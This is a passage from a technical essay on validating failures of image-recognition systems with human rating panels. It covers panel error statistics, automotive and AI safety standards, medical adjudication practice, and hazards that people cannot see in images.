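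The panel's error rates are estimates, so the final figure should include their uncertainty. Suppose that a majority panel accepts 90 of 100 valid known-answer images of suitable difficulty. The 95% interval for its acceptance rate runs from 83% to 94%. If the panel accepts 190 of the 300 failures and 10.4% of invalid images, the formula gives about 200 real failures, with a range from 189 to 220. With 600 valid passes, the best estimate of the failure rate is 25%, but 220 failures would make it 27%. Random variation in which images the generator produced adds about three percentage points either way. A claim that the system fails on "at most 25%" of such images would therefore be too strong.

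To be able to redo all of this, the tester should keep each image with its seed, its expected label and the version of the system that misread it, along with the exact form and every rater's individual answers, including those of excluded raters. If someone later discovers that one rater clicked at random, the tester can remove that rater's answers and recalculate.

### What standards and the law require

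Developers of safety-critical products usually have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. Several standards and one major law affect what developers must show about labels and test data, but all of them leave the design of a rating panel largely to the developer.

The most specific is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). According to Hawkins's summary, developers must analyse how shortcomings in a dataset could lead to violations of safety requirements, trace the dataset's requirements back to those for the AI system, and give each test case pass/fail criteria. The standard's introduction states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk aren't possible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly, so the standard concentrates on principles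 that each project can use to make its own safety argument.

Two worked examples illustrate that freedom. In Hawkins's example, the developers train the people who label the signs and check a random sample of their work. They also use generative AI to add glare and rain to pictures, and again check a random sample. This is close to a panel study, but the example doesn't state how many images the sample contains, how many people look at each one or how many bad ones would be too many. It does require people who had no part in developing the model to create the verification data, which is a rule worth copying.

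The other example, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), lists nine properties that a dataset should have under ISO/PAS 8800, including accuracy, correctness, independence and traceability, and turns some of them into tests. One test requires labelled pedestrians to be at most 70% hidden, but people can't reliably tell 69.9% from 70.1%. If a labeller's estimates typically miss by 5 points, a pedestrian who is actually 72% hidden will pass about a third of the time. Another test requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, and a dataset could pass it even if every annotation were wrong. Both tests are useful for catching missing data, but the safety case would also need evidence about how often labellers are wrong.

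ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. Developers who use it try to find unknown hazardous situations and reduce the risk from them. A failure on a generated image can add to the known hazards once it is confirmed, but if the panel wrongly rejects the image, the hazard stays unknown. This is another reason to have someone re-examine rejected images.

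UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles from the safety organisation UL (2023), covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including test data. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes topics that a safety case must address, but does not cover how to ensure that people are competent for their part in a vehicle's development. A safety case can rely on someone's qualification only if there is objective evidence of their abilities. By that criterion, a rater's score on realistic known-answer images is much better evidence than a 95% approval rate on a crowdsourcing platform.

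UL's rule for excluded conditions would also work well for rejected images. A developer may decide that a vehicle won't operate in snow, but must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk, for instance when snow falls without warning. Similarly, a tester who rejects 50 foggy images as unreadable should explain what the car will do when its camera captures similar fog.

The standard also requires an independent assessor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, says the assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Such an audit could confirm that a panel study exists and that its records are in order without anyone looking at the images again.

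AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its data requirements cover the same four topics as those in Hawkins's example: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In related guidance from the University of York, where researchers developed AMLAS, accuracy includes labelling errors as well as sensor errors. The university's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* focuses on whether test data cover the operating conditions and are separate from the training data. Each generated image can add to coverage only if its label is right, so the panel's error rate should be part of the coverage argument too.

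The EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of systems it classes as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, describe their labelling procedures in the technical documentation, and keep signed and dated test reports. These requirements support setting a panel's rules early and keeping records, but the Act doesn't specify an acceptable rate of labelling errors, a number of raters or a method for settling disagreements. The requirements don't apply directly to cars, but the EU must take them into account when it writes vehicle-approval rules.

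A developer could therefore follow these documents with a panel of two, a panel of 20 or no panel. A regulator or assessor would learn more by first asking how often the panel wrongly rejects real failures, and on which images the developer measured that, than by looking at the number of raters.

### Expert panels as a reference in medicine

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. To find out how well a new test detects a disease, they need to know who has it. For some diseases, no definitive test exists, or the one that exists is too dangerous to use on people who seem healthy. Researchers then often use the diagnosis of a panel of experts as the reference standard.

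Some of the precautions carry over. The experts shouldn't see the result of the new test, because then the test would influence the answer it is judged against. Researchers also try to apply the reference standard to patients with both positive and negative results. If they check only the positives, they can't tell how many cases the test missed, just as a panel that sees only a system's failures can't establish a failure rate.

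A medical panel can usually draw on information that the new test didn't have, such as the patient's history, laboratory results and what happened in the following months. Raters of a generated image have only the image, so they can correct a system that misreads visible evidence but can't supply evidence that isn't in the picture.

Medical researchers often settle disagreements by adjudication. Two or more doctors first judge a case separately. If they disagree, a senior doctor decides, or the group discusses the case until it reaches a consensus. To see what this could do for an image panel, take the 300 logged failures again, with two raters per image and a perfect adjudicator for the splits:

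| Each rater accepts | Images sent to the adjudicator | Real failures lost | Invalid images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of valid images | 51 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| 80% of valid images | 96 | 8 | 4 |

For the harder images, having an adjudicator settle disagreements between the first two raters is far better than requiring all three raters to agree, which misses 98 real failures. All the remaining errors are on images where the first two raters agreed, because the adjudicator never sees those. A tester should therefore also send the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed images.

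Real adjudicators make mistakes, and discussion can make their judgements less independent. If a senior radiologist explains why a shadow is a tumour and two colleagues change their minds, a 1–2 vote becomes 3–0. The result looks stronger, but the two changed votes are not independent judgements. Discussion is still worthwhile when someone has overlooked a detail and recognises it once a colleague points it out. Recording everyone's first answer and the reasons for any change lets readers judge whether adjudicators deferred to a colleague or recognised something they had missed.

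*DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a test for AI models built from 9,262 three-dimensional CT scans of the abdomen. Twenty-three radiologists marked 11,319 lesions and reached consensus on them over several rounds. A program then calculated the answers to the test questions from the outlines of organs and lesions. For example, it counted a spleen as enlarged if its volume was above 314.5 cubic centimetres.

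Two practising radiologists answered 200 of the questions. A junior radiologist who chose from listed options got 45% right, and a senior one who answered freely got 54.5%. The senior radiologist scored 70% on whether a finding was present but only 40% on measurements such as organ volume. The senior radiologist's scores on the four question types average exactly 54.5%, which suggests there were 50 questions of each type. With that few questions, the senior radiologist's true accuracy on whether a finding was present could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

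The radiologist's low score for measurement shows that a rater's competence depends on the question as well as the person. It doesn't make the radiologist a poor doctor, since few people can estimate the volume of a liver by eye and in practice software can measure it. The same expert could be reasonable at judging whether an image shows a lesion but bad at judging the lesion's size.

A tester who wants to claim that a system is at least as good as people needs a reference other than people's own answers. In the study, one AI model that the researchers had trained on questions of the same kind scored 66.3% on the full test, higher than either radiologist scored on their 200 questions. If the radiologists' answers had been the reference, they would have scored 100% by definition, and no model could have done better. Hawkins's example includes a claim of this kind, that the detector is no worse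 than a competent driver at spotting stop signs in fog. To support it, people and the detector would both have to look for signs whose presence the tester has established independently.

### Hazards that people cannot see

One objection to human panels is that raters may not be able to see a real hazard in an image. A camera on a dark road may produce an almost black picture with a pedestrian in front of the car. If raters call the picture invalid, the test is dropped from the evidence. If they label the road as empty, the system gets credit for reporting no pedestrian, although the car is about to hit one.

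Suppose a tester has 1,000 night-time frames, each with a pedestrian in the car's path, and people can see the pedestrian in 700 of them. The system detects the pedestrian in 680 of those 700 frames and in 60 of the other 300. Its miss rate is 3% (20 of 700) if the tester counts only the pedestrians people can see, and 26% (260 of 1,000) if the tester counts all of them. Both figures are correct, but a safety case for driving at night needs the second one.

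The work by Hu and colleagues has the same limit. They require that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either, and they describe this as the minimum to expect. The requirement no longer applies once frost is heavy enough to affect people's decisions, so a system could meet it perfectly and still be unsafe in heavy frost.

Other sensors can provide the ground truth for checking a panel's judgments. A thermal camera can pick out a warm body in the dark, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works as well at night as by day. But lidar can miss small objects and performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. Fog also hides objects from cameras and human eyes, so a panel and a lidar sensor may miss the same pedestrian. The best reference is a sensor whose weaknesses differ from the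 panel's, or a record of where the tester placed a dummy before the fog came in.

A simulator can provide better evidence because it contains a complete description of the scene. In Baresi and colleagues' tests, the lane-keeping software received restyled pictures, but its steering commands moved a car in the original simulation, so the simulator could determine whether the car had left the lane without human judgement. People were still needed to check that the restyled picture showed the same road. If the restyling had turned a left bend into a straight road, the simulator would have correctly recorded that the car left the lane, but the software would have had no way to detect the bend from the picture.

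One of their restyling methods reduced this problem by copying the road from the simulator's image and repainting only the surroundings. Another then refined the whole image, which made it more realistic but could change the road again. The more of an image a generative model redraws, the less reliably the original scene indicates what the image shows.

Knowing what was actually in the scene also doesn't settle which component is at fault. If the picture is black because the camera can't cope with the dark, retraining the recognition model on black pictures labelled "pedestrian" would be a mistake, because it would probably learn to report pedestrians whenever the picture is dark. The hazard is still real, and the remedy may be a better camera, a second sensor or a lower speed at night. It therefore makes sense to report two figures. The first is how often the recognition model misses what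 people can see in the picture, which a panel can help to establish. The second is how often the whole vehicle misses what is there, which requires ground truth from the physical scene or the simulation.

A digit generated from a latent vector is not a record of anything real that could determine its correct label. For such images, a well-run panel can support the claim that the system disagrees with competent readers, which is often the claim that matters for software that reads handwritten forms. For a generated X-ray or skin lesion, where the label is supposed to be a disease, the panel can show only that doctors would diagnose that disease from the image.
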